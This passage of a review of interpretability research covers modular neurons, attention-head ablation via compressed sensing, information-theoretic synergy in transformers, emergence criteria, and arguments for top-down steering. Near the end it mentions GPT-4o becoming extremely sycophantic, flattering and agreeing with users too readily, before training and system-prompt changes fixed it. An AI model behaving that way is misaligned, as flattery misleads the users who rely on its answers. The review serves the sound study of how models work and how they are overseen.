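In the most relevant of several controls, Han and colleagues replaced the neurons' activations with zero or with an average, which does remove activity that both prompts share. The contrast between domains survived in the model they tested, Qwen2.5-32B, but the damage was much smaller. Ablating formal neurons lowered performance on other formal tasks by 32.9 points with the original method, 8.0 with averages and 6.2 with zeros. For physical reasoning, the figures were 14.9, 1.8 and 3.7. Most of the original drop must therefore come from feeding the model evidence for the wrong answer, not from the loss of the neurons. Because the researchers zeroed only neurons that the paired prompts had picked out, this control can't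 reveal neurons that the pairs missed.

They also tried the top 5 per cent of neurons instead of the top 0.1. The overlap was then 14.1 per cent within domains and 10.2 per cent across them, a ratio of only 1.4, though larger sets overlap more by chance alone (about 2.6 per cent at this size). Ablating these larger sets in Qwen2.5-32B lowered scores by 43.0 points within domains and 16.6 across. Han and colleagues conclude that specialisation is concentrated in the most important neurons. That may be right, but the same figures would result if each domain used a small specialised group of neurons and a large shared one.

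One of the other two controls tests whether the tasks themselves, rather than the models, produce the pattern. The researchers repeated the analysis on GPT-2 small, which can handle most of the language tasks but does worse than chance in the reasoning domains. There it gets both prompts of a pair right in only 3 to 9 per cent of cases, while guessing would give 25 per cent. The gap between within-domain and cross-domain overlap was 0.37 standard deviations, compared with at least 0.68 in the large models. Han and colleagues describe this separation as an order of magnitude weaker, but it is about half as large. Without the language tasks the gap shrank to 0.17, so GPT-2 has little structure among the three kinds of reasoning. This fits the idea that modules appear along with competence. However, GPT-2 is also nearly 200 times smaller than the smallest of the other models, and size alone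 might explain the difference.

Tasks within a domain also share vocabulary, which could explain why their neurons overlap. However, grouping the tasks by prompt similarity gave a Rand index of 0.39 at best, recovering the domains much less well than neuron overlap did. Belonging to the same domain still predicted higher overlap after adjustment for prompt similarity, although the coefficient was only 0.14 with the best measure of sentence meaning, compared with 0.38 to 0.47 with cruder measures. Shared wording therefore explains only part of the overlap. Neither this control nor the one with GPT-2 tests for processing that all domains share.

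### Finding heads by switching off random groups

The search by Bair and colleagues for attention heads avoids this problem. It switches heads off entirely, so it will detect a head that matters equally for every prompt. But it requires many tests. Testing the heads of Llama-3.1-8B one at a time takes 1,024 evaluations of the model, and choosing five heads greedily, with a fresh round of tests after each choice, takes 5,120.

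They reduce this number with compressed sensing, a technique from signal processing. Each evaluation switches off a random group of heads. If one head is worth 30 points and nearly all the others are worth nothing, every group that contains it will score about 30 points lower, and a few such groups are enough to single it out. To work out the effects of all the heads together, Bair and colleagues use a form of regression called the Lasso, which finds the values of β₀ and x that minimise

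(1/2M) Σᵢ (yᵢ − β₀ − Σⱼ Φᵢⱼxⱼ)² + λ Σⱼ |xⱼ|

Here M is the number of evaluations, yᵢ is the accuracy in evaluation i, and β₀ is the accuracy with all heads working. Φᵢⱼ is 1 if head j is off in evaluation i and 0 otherwise, and xⱼ is the effect of switching off head j. The first term measures how badly the estimated effects fit the observed accuracies. The second penalises every nonzero effect, and λ sets the size of the penalty. Most heads end up with an effect of exactly zero, and the heads with the most negative effects are the candidates.

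The method rests on two assumptions. *Sparsity* means that only a small number of heads, k, out of the total N matter much for the task. *Additivity* means that the effect of removing several heads is roughly the sum of their separate effects. If both hold, the theory says that the number of evaluations needed grows in proportion to k ln(N/k). For five heads out of 1,024,

5 × ln(1,024 / 5) ≈ 5 × 5.32 ≈ 27

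This holds only up to a constant factor, which the theory does not specify here. In practice, Bair and colleagues used 100 or 200 evaluations for their preferred version of the method, which switches off every head about equally often. That is still 5 to 10 times fewer evaluations than testing each head once.

Additivity is the more doubtful assumption, because it fails for a head that has a backup. On word problems, the researchers switched off 2 per cent of Llama-3.1-8B's heads in each of 100 evaluations, so any given pair of heads would be off together in only 0.02 × 0.02 × 100 = 0.04 evaluations on average. The regression would therefore miss both a head and its backup, which makes it poor at finding capabilities that the network carries redundantly.

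For mathematics, removing the top five heads lowered accuracy on school word problems by 41 points in Llama-3.1-8B and by 60 in Qwen2.5-7B. For code, the drop ranged from 7 points in the smallest Llama model to 49 in the smallest Qwen. Swearing and rhyming also depended on a few heads. Average scores on general language tests never fell by more than 4 points. The Llama model's five mathematics heads were found using only word problems, but removing them also lowered its accuracy on bare sums, which suggests that they serve arithmetic in general rather than one dataset.

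Five heads is an upper limit, chosen to allow for noise. In Llama-3.1-8B, two heads account for most of the loss on word problems. Bair and colleagues point out that Nikankin and colleagues described both in 2024 and found that one attends mainly to the first number in a sum and the other to the second. If so, these heads seem to fetch the numbers for a calculation done elsewhere, which would explain why arithmetic fails without them and why they can't do it alone. The identity of the other three heads is much less certain. A search with 100 evaluations found, on average, only a third of the five heads that ranked highest when tested one at a time, and a search with 300 found about half.

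The search also found a few *universal heads* that many tasks depend on, which Han and colleagues' method could hardly have found. Removing a single head in the second layer of Llama-3.1-8B lowered accuracy by 81 points in mathematics, 63 in code and 38 on general language tests. The model then answered every programming exercise with the same function for recognising prime numbers. However, removing the universal head of Qwen2.5-7B raised its average score for swearing and rhyming by 21 points. Bair and colleagues excluded these heads before measuring how specific the others are, so the small losses on general tests are partly a result of selection. Still, they excluded no more than four heads per model, and the remaining heads could also have turned out to affect many tasks.

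Some capabilities had no such heads. Removing the top five heads in Llama-3.1-8B lowered scores on a benchmark of hazardous knowledge in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity by about 3 points or less. In the two smaller Llama models, removing one head brought scores on this benchmark down to near chance, but it did the same to scores on MMLU, a test of general academic knowledge. Both benchmarks use multiple-choice questions about facts, so specialised units can serve a type of question instead of a type of thinking. The same concern applies to Han and colleagues' physical domain, because seven of its nine tasks use the same template with two worked examples.

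Bair and colleagues also conclude that larger models localise their capabilities more strongly, but their figures for word problems support this only loosely. Removing five heads lowered the scores of the Llama models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters by 23, 41 and 41 points, and those of the Qwen models with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters by 32, 60 and 23 points. The smallest Llama model lost a larger share of its original score than the largest did.

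### Studies that find weaker separation

Language models have long been better at grammar than at reasoning, and some researchers have proposed that separate machinery for the two would help. Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025), in *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, asked whether models already have it. *Formal* competence here means getting the form of language right, such as making verbs agree, and is unrelated to formal reasoning. *Functional* competence means using language to do something, such as recalling a capital city or tracking which object is in which box. They studied five tasks of each kind in five models with two to eight billion parameters. For each task, they looked for the smallest circuit of connections between components that preserved at least 85 per cent of the model's performance, so the circuits are sufficient by construction.

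If grammar had its own module, the circuits for formal tasks should overlap heavily with one another and barely with the rest. The median overlap was 0.15 between two formal tasks, 0.11 between two functional tasks, and 0.11 between a formal and a functional one. When an algorithm grouped the tasks by overlap, the groups mixed formal and functional tasks. The highest overlap, 0.43, was between naming a country's capital and naming the country a capital belongs to, which are nearly the same task. This makes it more likely that close variants of a task account for some of the within-domain overlap that Han and colleagues report. Three of their eight language tasks test whether a noun agrees with "this" or "these".

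Every circuit that Hanna and colleagues found included all of the model's MLP blocks, which they describe as a shared "MLP backbone". This is compatible with Han and colleagues locating their modules inside these blocks, because two tasks can both need a block while using different neurons in it.

A different measure gave more support to the modular view. Hanna and colleagues ran each circuit on the other tasks and measured how much of the full model's performance it reproduced. Circuits for formal tasks reproduced a median of 11 per cent on other formal tasks, and circuits for functional tasks reproduced 14 per cent on other functional tasks. When circuits were run on tasks of the other type, the medians were 1 and 5 per cent. All the formal tasks clustered together when the researchers grouped tasks by this measure, and the split was even clearer when they built circuits from whole components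 or from single entries of the components' outputs. They argue that this measure is a fairer test than overlap because it gives more weight to the connections that matter most. But a circuit that reproduces only about a tenth of the model's performance on a related task is far from a general module for grammar. Li and Subramani's results also count against the modular view.

Huang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Capability Localization*, argue that capabilities have a location even though single facts don't. They applied three published methods for locating a fact to several wordings of the same fact in GPT-J, an older open model. The locations a method found for different wordings overlapped by at most 37.3 per cent. They then scored neurons over a whole dataset instead of a single fact and kept those with unusually high or low scores. For school word problems, they report that the selected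 neurons overlap by 96.42 per cent. This is impressively consistent, but it doesn't show that the neurons are specific to word problems, because neurons that the model needs for any English text would recur just as reliably.

Huang and colleagues also tried to separate the kind of task from its content. They paired a request for the answer to "1+1=?" with a request for Python code for "1+1=?", and did the same for a thousand such items. The neurons for the two requests in a pair overlapped by 15.6 per cent on average. The neurons common to all the requests for an answer came to 7.3 per cent, and those common to all the requests for code came to 8.6 per cent. Huang and colleagues take the last two figures as a sign that each kind of task has its own neurons. The comparison is hard to interpret because the first figure is an average over pairs, while the other two count only neurons shared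 by every prompt in a large set.

Modules can also consist of features from sparse autoencoders. *NeuroCogMap Reveals Cognitive Organization of Large Language Models* (Sun, Lu and colleagues, 2026) groups these features into "parcels" according to the tasks that activate them. The researchers tried between 10 and 300 parcels for Gemma 2 2B and settled on 270. Suppressing the parcels most strongly linked to a capability lowered the probability of the correct answer more than suppressing unrelated parcels did, and parcels in one model had partial counterparts in two others. But the links are looser than the word "module" suggests, because each capability draws on a weighted set of parcels, and the more advanced capabilities draw on more varied ones. Clustering methods return clusters whether or not the model has modules, so the suppression tests are better evidence than the map itself.

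### How much the likeness to the brain shows

Han and colleagues ask whether specialisation is necessary for intelligence or an accident of how brains evolved. Differences between people show that some features of the brain aren't necessary. Most people process language mainly in the left hemisphere, but some use the right and speak just as well. Children who lose a whole hemisphere to epilepsy surgery can grow up with close to normal abilities. But nearly everyone has the same specialised networks: one for language, one for reasoning about other minds, one for intuitive physics, and the "multiple demand" network, which handles mathematics, logic and computer code. Studying people alone therefore can't show whether an intelligent system could do without this division.

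Biologists infer that echolocation is a good solution to a problem because bats and whales evolved it separately. Han and colleagues reason the same way about modules, with language models as a second case alongside the brain. They also use the comparison to test the idea that brains specialise to save energy. The brain consumes about 20 per cent of the body's energy, and giving each kind of task its own neurons saves energy by keeping most of the others quiet. Training a transformer involves no such saving, since nothing in the objective penalises active neurons. If transformers develop modules anyway, then saving energy isn't necessary for specialisation, and this is the most secure conclusion that Han and colleagues draw about the brain.

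They suggest instead that neurons specialise because abilities would otherwise interfere with each other. A model that predicts the next word of a detective novel may have to follow the grammar, the suspects' motives and the path of a bullet at once, and separate neurons keep these from getting mixed up. Separate neurons also let training improve one ability without damaging another. The idea is plausible, but the experiments don't test it.

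The analogy with bats and whales is weaker than it looks, because those animals evolved echolocation independently, while language models learn from text written by people whose brains already have the specialised networks. Code and emotions also rarely appear in the same text, so a network might develop separate neurons for them whether or not intelligence in general requires it. Finding the pattern in six models does little to rule out this explanation, since all six are transformers trained on human text.

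The match with the brain is also partly an assumption. Han and colleagues assigned tasks to domains by what neuroscientists believe about each brain network, and they acknowledge that nobody has tested many of these tasks in a brain scanner. The human language network responds similarly to syntax and word meanings, whereas Hanna and colleagues found little overlap between model circuits for such tasks. They also note that neuroscientists disagree about the language network, with some objecting to the reliance on brain imaging and others to the separation of formal from functional language. Sun and colleagues report that their parcels help to predict human brain activity during language comprehension, but make the comparison "without implying biological equivalence". Two systems that process the same story will carry some of the same information however they are organised.

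A stronger test of the general principle would use a capable network trained on something other than human writing, such as video or physical interaction, and would determine the number of groups from the data.

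## The integration view: information carried jointly by many components

Two of the five arithmetic heads that Bair and colleagues found in Llama-3.1-8B each attend mainly to a different number in a sum. Suppose that each head passes on the last digit of its number, and that all ten digits are equally likely. Together, these two digits determine the last digit of the answer, but neither digit alone provides any information about it. If the first number ends in 7, for example, the answer is still equally likely to end in any digit.

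On the integration view, many components jointly carry some of the information in a network, no single component contains it, and researchers can measure how much of it there is. Whereas the circuit view describes a network's organisation one connection at a time, the integration view uses information theory to measure how much components depend on each other, without first working out what any of them computes.

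### Splitting information into four terms

The starting point is entropy, which measures uncertainty in bits. For a variable Y,

H(Y) = −Σ p(y) log₂ p(y)

A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit. The mutual information between X and Y is the average amount by which learning X reduces the uncertainty about Y:

I(X;Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|X)

If two sources X₁ and X₂ both carry information about Y, adding their separate contributions doesn't necessarily give the total. The sum counts shared information twice and leaves out information that only the two together reveal. Partial information decomposition, which Paul Williams and Randall Beer proposed in 2010, splits the total into four terms. *Redundant* information (Red) is available from either source, *unique* information (Un₁ and Un₂) is available from one source but not the other, and *synergistic* information (Syn) is available only from both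 together. *Greater than the parts* (Mediano, Rosas and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of human eyesight. Information about colour is redundant because it remains available with one eye closed, while the depth information that comes from comparing the two eyes' images is synergistic.

The terms satisfy three equations:

I(X₁,X₂;Y) = Red + Un₁ + Un₂ + Syn

I(X₁;Y) = Red + Un₁

I(X₂;Y) = Red + Un₂

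Data can supply the three quantities on the left, but there are four unknowns on the right, so the decomposition needs one more rule. Riedl and Rosas (2026), in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*, describe a common choice, the minimum-mutual-information rule:

Red = min{I(X₁;Y), I(X₂;Y)}

This treats all the information the less informative source carries about Y as also carried by the other source. The other three terms then follow by subtraction.

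Three small cases illustrate the terms. In the XOR ("exclusive or") and AND cases, X₁ and X₂ are independent fair bits. Under XOR, Y is 1 if they differ and 0 otherwise. Under AND, Y is 1 if both are 1 and 0 otherwise. In the copying case, X₁, X₂ and Y are all the same fair bit.

| Case | X₁ alone | X₂ alone | Both | Redundant | Unique (each) | Synergistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XOR | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
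| Copies | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| AND | 0.311 | 0.311 | 0.811 | 0.311 | 0 | 0.5 |

XOR is pure synergy, like the last digit of the sum, and copying is pure redundancy. For AND, Y is 1 a quarter of the time, so its entropy is

H(Y) = −¼ log₂ ¼ − ¾ log₂ ¾ ≈ 0.811 bits

If X₁ is 0, Y must be 0, and if X₁ is 1, Y is equally likely to be 0 or 1. Learning X₁ reduces the uncertainty about Y from 0.811 bits to an average of 0.5 bits, so it supplies 0.311 bits. X₂ supplies the same amount. Under the rule, all 0.311 bits are redundant and the remaining 0.5 bits are synergy.

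The values for AND depend on the definition used. Riedl and Rosas work through another one, which counts as synergy only what can be learned about Y from a signal that carries no information about either input alone. For AND, the best such signal is whether the inputs differ. If they differ, Y is 0, and if they match, Y is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so the synergy is 0.311 bits instead of 0.5. Riedl and Rosas note that many definitions agree in practice, but that some of the properties researchers want are incompatible, so no definition is best for every purpose.

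The minimum rule gives a stranger result when Y is simply the pair (X₁, X₂), two independent bits side by side. Each source supplies its own bit, so one would expect 2 bits of unique information and nothing else. The separate contributions are 1 bit each and the total is 2, so the rule reports 1 bit of redundancy, no unique information and 1 bit of synergy. Subtracting the second and third equations from the first shows why:

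Syn − Red = I(X₁,X₂;Y) − I(X₁;Y) − I(X₂;Y)

The data determine the right-hand side, so a rule that overstates redundancy overstates synergy by the same amount. Riedl and Rosas accept that the minimum rule gives only an upper bound on redundancy, except in special cases. They recommend that researchers test their methods on simple cases with known answers before trusting a synergy estimate.

### Following information through time

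A network's activity changes from token to token, and one can ask how its present state informs its next one. For two parts, the quantity to decompose is the time-delayed mutual information:

I(X₁,ₜ, X₂,ₜ; X₁,ₜ₊₁, X₂,ₜ₊₁)

Integrated information decomposition, the extension that Mediano and colleagues review, classifies information by how the parts carry it now and how they carry it at the next step. Two parts can carry information in four ways at each time, which gives 16 terms. Information in the Red→Red term is available from either part at both times, as when two parts hold copies of a bit that persists. Information in the Syn→Syn term is available only from the two parts together, at both times.

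Rosas, Mediano and colleagues (2020) give an example of such persistent synergy in *Reconciling emergences*. The parity of a row of bits (whether the number of ones is odd or even) tends to stay the same, while everything else about the row changes at random. No single bit predicts anything about the next state, including its own next value, but the parity predicts its own future even though it is only a property of the bits.

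### A synergistic core in the middle layers

Urbina-Rodriguez, Fountas and colleagues (2026), in *A Brain-like Synergistic Core in LLMs Drives Behaviour and Learning*, applied this method to models from the Gemma 3, Llama 3, Qwen 3 and DeepSeek families. Each model generated 100 tokens in reply to each of 60 prompts in six categories, from correcting grammar to writing a dialogue in which one character comforts another. At every token, the researchers recorded the norm, or length, of each attention head's output vector, producing a series of 100 numbers for each head and prompt. For DeepSeek V2 Lite, a mixture-of-experts model, they recorded the experts' outputs instead.

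They then took every pair of heads, calculated the Syn→Syn and Red→Red terms, and averaged them over the prompts. A head's synergy is its average over all the pairs it belongs to, and its redundancy is calculated in the same way. Finally, they ranked the heads on both measures and subtracted:

synergy-redundancy rank = rank by synergy − rank by redundancy

For example, in a model with 100 heads, a head that ranks 90th for synergy and 20th for redundancy (where 100 is the highest) would score 70.

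Averaged by layer, the scores form an arch, low in the early layers, high in the middle and low again near the output. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues call the middle part a *synergistic core*, after a similar finding in the human brain, where synergy is strongest in the regions that combine information from several senses and support abstract thought. The arch appeared in all the model families, and in DeepSeek V2 Lite it appeared among the experts. It develops during training. In Pythia-1B, an open model with published snapshots from different stages of training, the arch was absent at first and formed gradually.

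The arch shows where synergy is relatively high, but the scores can't show that a layer has more synergy than redundancy in bits. Subtracting ranks always places some heads at the top and others at the bottom, even in a network with hardly any synergy.

The restriction to pairs is more serious. If Y is the parity of three independent fair bits, any two of the bits give no information about Y, so an analysis of pairs would find no synergy. A model with 1,024 heads has 523,776 pairs but about 178 million triples, and Riedl and Rosas put the limit for a full decomposition at about five sources. The study therefore could not detect the cases that best fit the integration view, in which many components jointly carry information that no small group carries.

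Using the norm also discards most of the information in a head's output. The vectors (3, 4) and (4, −3) both have length 5 but point in different directions. In the indirect-object circuit of GPT-2 small, a name mover head could write "Mary" or "John" with equal strength, and the two outputs would look identical in this analysis. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues acknowledge this simplification and their omission of the MLP blocks. They measured how the strengths of two heads' outputs jointly predict the later strengths of the same two outputs. This is quite different from measuring information about the answer to a problem, although Riedl and Rosas define emergence by synergistic information about "task-relevant outcomes".

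Estimates of synergy also depend on the redundancy rule. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues name Williams and Beer's original rule, which takes the minimum separately for each value of Y and then averages. Riedl and Rosas say the study used the simpler minimum rule. Both rules give 1 bit of redundancy, and therefore 1 bit of synergy, for the pair of independent bits, so using either might attribute synergy to two heads that merely vary independently. It is unclear how much this affects the Syn→Syn term. Repeating the analysis with a rule that handles independent bits correctly would help to settle this.

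### Damaging the core and training it

Rankings of this kind only describe activity, so the researchers also intervened. They switched off heads one after another, starting with the most synergistic, and measured how far the model's predictions moved from those of the intact model. Both versions read the same text, which the intact model had written, so early differences could not accumulate. The measure was the Kullback–Leibler divergence, averaged over the T tokens of the reply:

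divergence = (1/T) Σₜ Σₓ p(x) log [p(x) / q(x)]

Here p(x) and q(x) are the probabilities that the intact and damaged models assign to token x at step t. Removing heads in order of synergy changed the predictions more than removing them in random order, and the same was true of the experts in DeepSeek V2 Lite.

A large change in predictions does not always mean a loss of ability, so Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues ran a second test on MATH, a benchmark of competition problems. When they added random noise to the weights of the most synergistic quarter of the heads, accuracy fell much further than when they did the same to a random quarter. Disturbing the most redundant heads reduced accuracy the least. This fits the theory, since other heads can supply redundant information if one fails.

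However, the most synergistic heads are concentrated in the middle layers, while randomly selected heads come from all layers and the redundant heads come mainly from the first and last layers. Noise in the middle layers might do more damage regardless of how synergistic the heads there are. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues do not describe a control that matched heads by layer. Such a control would disturb the most synergistic heads within each layer in one run, and an equal number of the least synergistic heads from the same layers in another. If the damage still differed, synergy would be a much better explanation than position.

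Evidence about the layers themselves is mixed. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues cite other researchers' studies in which removing a model's middle layers caused little loss of performance. They reply that those studies may have used tasks that require little integration, which is possible, but they haven't tested it. Many tasks in Llama-3.1-8B also depend on the universal head, which is in the second layer, where synergy should be low.

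Even a layer-matched result would not show whether the heads matter because of their synergy, since removing a head with unique information also does damage. Removing heads in pairs would be a better test. Suppose the answer to a yes-or-no question is the XOR of what two heads carry. Removing either head reduces accuracy from 100 to 50 per cent, and removing both does no further harm. If the heads are copies of each other, removing one has no effect and removing both reduces accuracy to 50 per cent. If they contribute separately, the loss from removing both should roughly equal the sum of the losses from removing each one alone.

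In the last experiment, Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues tried to improve Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a small model specialised in mathematics, by training only half of its heads. They trained the more synergistic half, the more redundant half or a random half. Under supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate worked solutions, the three versions did not differ significantly. Under reinforcement learning, in which the model generates its own solutions and receives rewards for good ones, training the synergistic half produced the highest scores on MATH. The effect size, Hedges' g, was about 1.4 compared with the random half and 5.0 compared with the redundant half.

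Hedges' g is the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread between runs, with a correction for small samples. A value of 5.0 means the gap between the two conditions was large compared with the variation between runs, but the gain itself may have been small. If the scores in each condition had a standard deviation of 0.3 percentage points, a g of 5.0 would correspond to a gain of roughly 1.5 points. There were only five runs per condition, and the researchers kept the best of six evaluations from each.

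A random half shares about half its heads with the synergistic core, so it should score between the synergistic and redundant halves. The much larger gap between those two halves suggests that training only the redundant heads hurts performance at least as much as training only the synergistic heads helps it. Layer position is a confound here too, since the redundant half comes mostly from the early and late layers.

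Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues explain the contrast between the two training methods by saying that supervised fine-tuning encourages memorisation, which can happen anywhere in the network, while reinforcement learning encourages generalisation, which needs the core. But they used different training data for the two methods (OpenMathInstruct-2, a set of worked solutions, for one and MATH's own training problems for the other), so the experiment can't separate the effect of the method from that of the data.

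### Three tests of emergence

Riedl and Rosas want researchers to stop calling an AI system emergent merely because it does something surprising. They propose that a system shows emergence only if it carries synergistic information, and they set out three tests for synergy in a system that changes over time. (Another approach to causal emergence, based on "effective information", compares coarse and detailed descriptions of a system by their causal power.)

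The *emergence capacity* test checks whether a system could have any emergent property, without identifying which one. It treats the present states of two parts as the sources and their joint future state as the target, calculates the synergy, and usually takes the median over all pairs. The test has the same problem with independent bits. If two bits each keep their value and never affect each other, their joint future state is the same as their present one, so the minimum rule gives 1 bit of synergy. Riedl and Rosas warn that autocorrelation, the tendency of a series to resemble its own recent past, can look like synergy, and they advise comparing any result with data in which the parts don't interact.

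The *unique information* criterion tests a particular macro variable V, such as the centre of a flock of birds. Researchers calculate V from the parts, so it can't contain anything that all the parts together lack. It may still predict something about the future of the system that no single part predicts:

Un(Vₜ; Xₜ₊ℓ | Xₜ) > 0

Here X stands for the states of all the parts and ℓ for the time lag. Riedl and Rosas consider this the most rigorous test, but it requires the joint statistics of all the parts, which are infeasible to obtain for a large network.

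The *practical* criterion, which comes from Rosas and colleagues, needs only one part at a time. It takes how well V predicts its own future and subtracts what each part predicts about that future:

Ψ = I(Vₜ; Vₜ₊ℓ) − Σₖ I(Xₖ,ₜ; Vₜ₊ℓ)

A positive Ψ is enough to establish emergence in this sense, under any definition of redundancy. Rosas and colleagues calculated Ψ for the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to simple rules and form stable patterns called particles. On a grid of 225 cells, the types of particle present at the start carried 0.99 bits of information about the types present 1,000 steps later. The individual cells together accounted for about 0.41 bits, leaving a Ψ of 0.58.

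By these standards, Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues have evidence of a capacity for emergence, but they specify no macro variable, so they haven't shown that arithmetic, or any other capability, is an emergent property of the network. More synergy also doesn't guarantee more ability. Riedl and Rosas describe an experiment in which groups of ten language-model agents proposed numbers that had to add up to a hidden target. The groups passed both the capacity test and the practical test, but neither synergy nor redundancy alone predicted which groups succeeded. Success depended on having both synergy and redundancy, so that the agents pursued the same goal in complementary roles.

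### Why copies make the practical test negative

Ψ can be negative in a system that does have synergy. Suppose n parts all hold the same fair bit, which never changes, and V is that bit. V predicts its own future perfectly, which is worth 1 bit, but so does each of the n parts:

Ψ = 1 − n

With ten parts, Ψ is −9 because the formula subtracts the same bit ten times. It should be zero, since there is no synergy here.

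This can hide synergy. For example, each of the ten parts could also have a second bit that changes at random, while the parity of these second bits stays constant. If V consists of the shared bit and the parity, it predicts 2 bits of its own future. Each part still predicts only the shared bit, so Ψ = 2 − 10 = −8, even though the parity is one bit of synergy. Rosas and colleagues therefore treat a negative result as inconclusive. Large language models probably contain a lot of redundancy, as backup heads suggest, so the practical test could easily miss synergy in them.

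Sas, Rosas and colleagues (2026), in *Improved estimators of causal emergence for large systems*, correct for this by adding back the information that all the parts share. The sum subtracts this information n times when once would do, so the first correction is

corrected Ψ = Ψ + (n − 1) × (information shared by all n parts)

This correctly gives 0 for the ten copies and 1 for the system with the constant parity. The score rose from −1.39 to 0.66 for a simulated flock of ten birds circling in a rigid formation, and from −0.01 to 0.98 for real schools of ten fish.

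The correction requires a rule for redundancy, so it gives up the main advantage of the practical test. Sas and colleagues used the minimum rule. Take ten independent bits that never change, and let V be the full list of them. V predicts 10 bits of its own future and the parts predict 1 bit each, so Ψ is correctly 0. But the minimum rule treats the parts as sharing 1 bit, and the correction adds 9. The corrected score then indicates strong emergence in a system whose parts never interact. Fish that swim close together probably do share much of their information, so their corrected score may be roughly right, but it doesn't guarantee emergence as a positive uncorrected Ψ would.

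### A synergistic core is also a location

Synergy between two heads means that the information can't be assigned to either one, but the pair still has a location. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues rank individual heads, find the high-ranking ones in particular layers, and choose which heads to damage or train on that basis. The core overlaps with the layers that hold most of Han and colleagues' specialised neurons. People sometimes take synergy as evidence against localisation, and Riedl and Rosas describe synergistic information as non-local, but Riedl and Rosas also list the middle layers as Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues' evidence of localisation.

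Whether information is synergistic also depends on how the system is divided into parts. Mediano and colleagues show this with XOR. If the parts are X₁ and X₂, the bit Y = X₁ XOR X₂ is entirely synergistic. If the parts are instead Z₁ = X₁ XOR X₂ and Z₂ = X₁, then Z₁ equals Y, and the same bit is unique information held by Z₁. They consider this appropriate for a theory about wholes and parts, since a different division into parts should give a different answer.

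A transformer can make a change of this kind itself. When two heads each supply one of the digits to be added, the last digit of the answer is synergistic between them, but a later unit that reads both can respond to the combination. The lookup-table features that Ameisen and colleagues found in Claude 3.5 Haiku do this. A single feature a few layers later can therefore carry information that no single head holds, and a circuit diagram can show where the two digits are combined.

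The core is also much larger than the groups of heads that Bair and colleagues identified. In a model with 1,024 heads, a quarter would be 256, compared with five for arithmetic. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues report no experiment in which the core works with the other heads removed, so their evidence bears on whether the core is necessary, but not on whether it is sufficient. Their noise test used only mathematics problems, so it can't show whether the core is specific to mathematics or serves everything the model does.

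## The top-down view: studying and steering a network through directions in its activations

Researchers who take the top-down approach look for a direction in activation space that accompanies a behaviour, and try to control the behaviour by adding a vector along that direction. The circuit, modular and integration views all start from parts of the network instead. The review *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024) contrasts top-down work on whole concepts with mechanistic interpretability, the "bottom-up" study of neurons, features and circuits.

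### The argument from complex systems

Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025), in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, an essay in the online publication AI Frontiers, defend the top-down approach, which Hendrycks helped to develop. Their main argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A complex system has a huge number of parts with many weak, nonlinear connections, and it has properties that a small number of the same parts would lack.
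2. Scientists cannot in practice understand such a system by working up from its smallest parts. Meteorologists don't trace every molecule in the atmosphere, and few psychologists try to explain behaviour neuron by neuron.
3. Large neural networks are complex systems.
4. Research on them should therefore start from high-level properties, which in a network means patterns of activity across many neurons.

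The comparison with weather supports a weaker conclusion. Weather models ignore molecules, but they still divide the atmosphere into local cells and calculate how each cell affects its neighbours, so choosing a coarser unit is compatible with localisation. Circuit researchers have already moved from studying single parameters to studying heads and features. Kästner and Crook answer the complexity objection by arguing that nobody needs to inspect all 175 billion parameters of GPT-3 one by one, because a pattern can involve many parameters and recur in many places. They treat decomposability as a matter of degree, and think researchers can discover how decomposable a network is only by trying to decompose it.

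Hendrycks and Hiscott also point out that models often keep most of their behaviour when researchers remove entire layers. They infer that the organisation between components matters more than the components in isolation. I think the finding is better evidence of redundancy, because a network that depended on a precise overall organisation should perform much worse after losing a layer. The finding also doesn't hold for every component, since Llama-3.1-8B loses most of its mathematical ability without its universal head.

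Their argument from compression is stronger. The weights of a leading model fill terabytes, while an explanation that a person can hold in mind might take less than a kilobyte. If such a short description captured everything the model does, a far smaller model should have been possible. A summary must therefore leave out unusual cases, which are often where a system becomes dangerous. This is evidence against a short, complete explanation of a whole model, but single functions can have short explanations. According to Kästner and Crook, the researchers who discovered the curve circuit in InceptionV1 could explain its algorithm in a few sentences. The compression argument also applies to the top-down approach, since a direction in Llama 3.3 70B is a list of 8,192 numbers and leaves out nearly everything about a network with 70 billion parameters.

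Hendrycks and Hiscott also cite the field's record. In 2021, researchers found that a neuron in the language model BERT seemed to respond to a clear pattern in one set of sentences but to a different pattern in another. In 2023, a DeepMind team spent months finding the components behind one task in Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, and those components did worse when the format of the task changed slightly. In March 2025, Google DeepMind deprioritised sparse autoencoders after they did worse than a simple baseline at detecting harmful intent in users' messages. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, the company's interpretability team describes a wider shift from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems on which it can measure practical progress.

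Defenders of interpretability accept part of this criticism. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (Potts, 2025) lists cases in which analysis led to better models, but finds no comparable success in safety. When GPT-4o became extremely sycophantic, flattering and agreeing with users too readily, people noticed the problem from its behaviour, and OpenAI fixed it by changing the training and the system prompt. As far as the public knows, neither circuits nor directions played any part, so this example doesn't favour the top-down view over circuit analysis.

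### Predicting a system without running it

A system is *computationally irreducible* if the only way to learn its future state is to let it pass through every state in between. The Earth's orbit is different, because an astronomer can calculate the Earth's position millions of years from now without simulating each day. Park (2022) argues in *The limited upside of interpretability* that ecosystems and brains are irreducible as they interact with their surroundings, and that advanced AI systems probably will be too. If so, even complete knowledge of a network would not let researchers predict how it will behave in an environment they haven't tested.

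Coarse models can still make reliable predictions about such systems, but only about a few things. An ecologist may be able to predict the mix of species in a forest but not which tree will fill a particular gap. Park therefore prefers simple safety measures based on coarse models, such as limiting the actions available to an AI, over plans that depend on interpreting its internal data.

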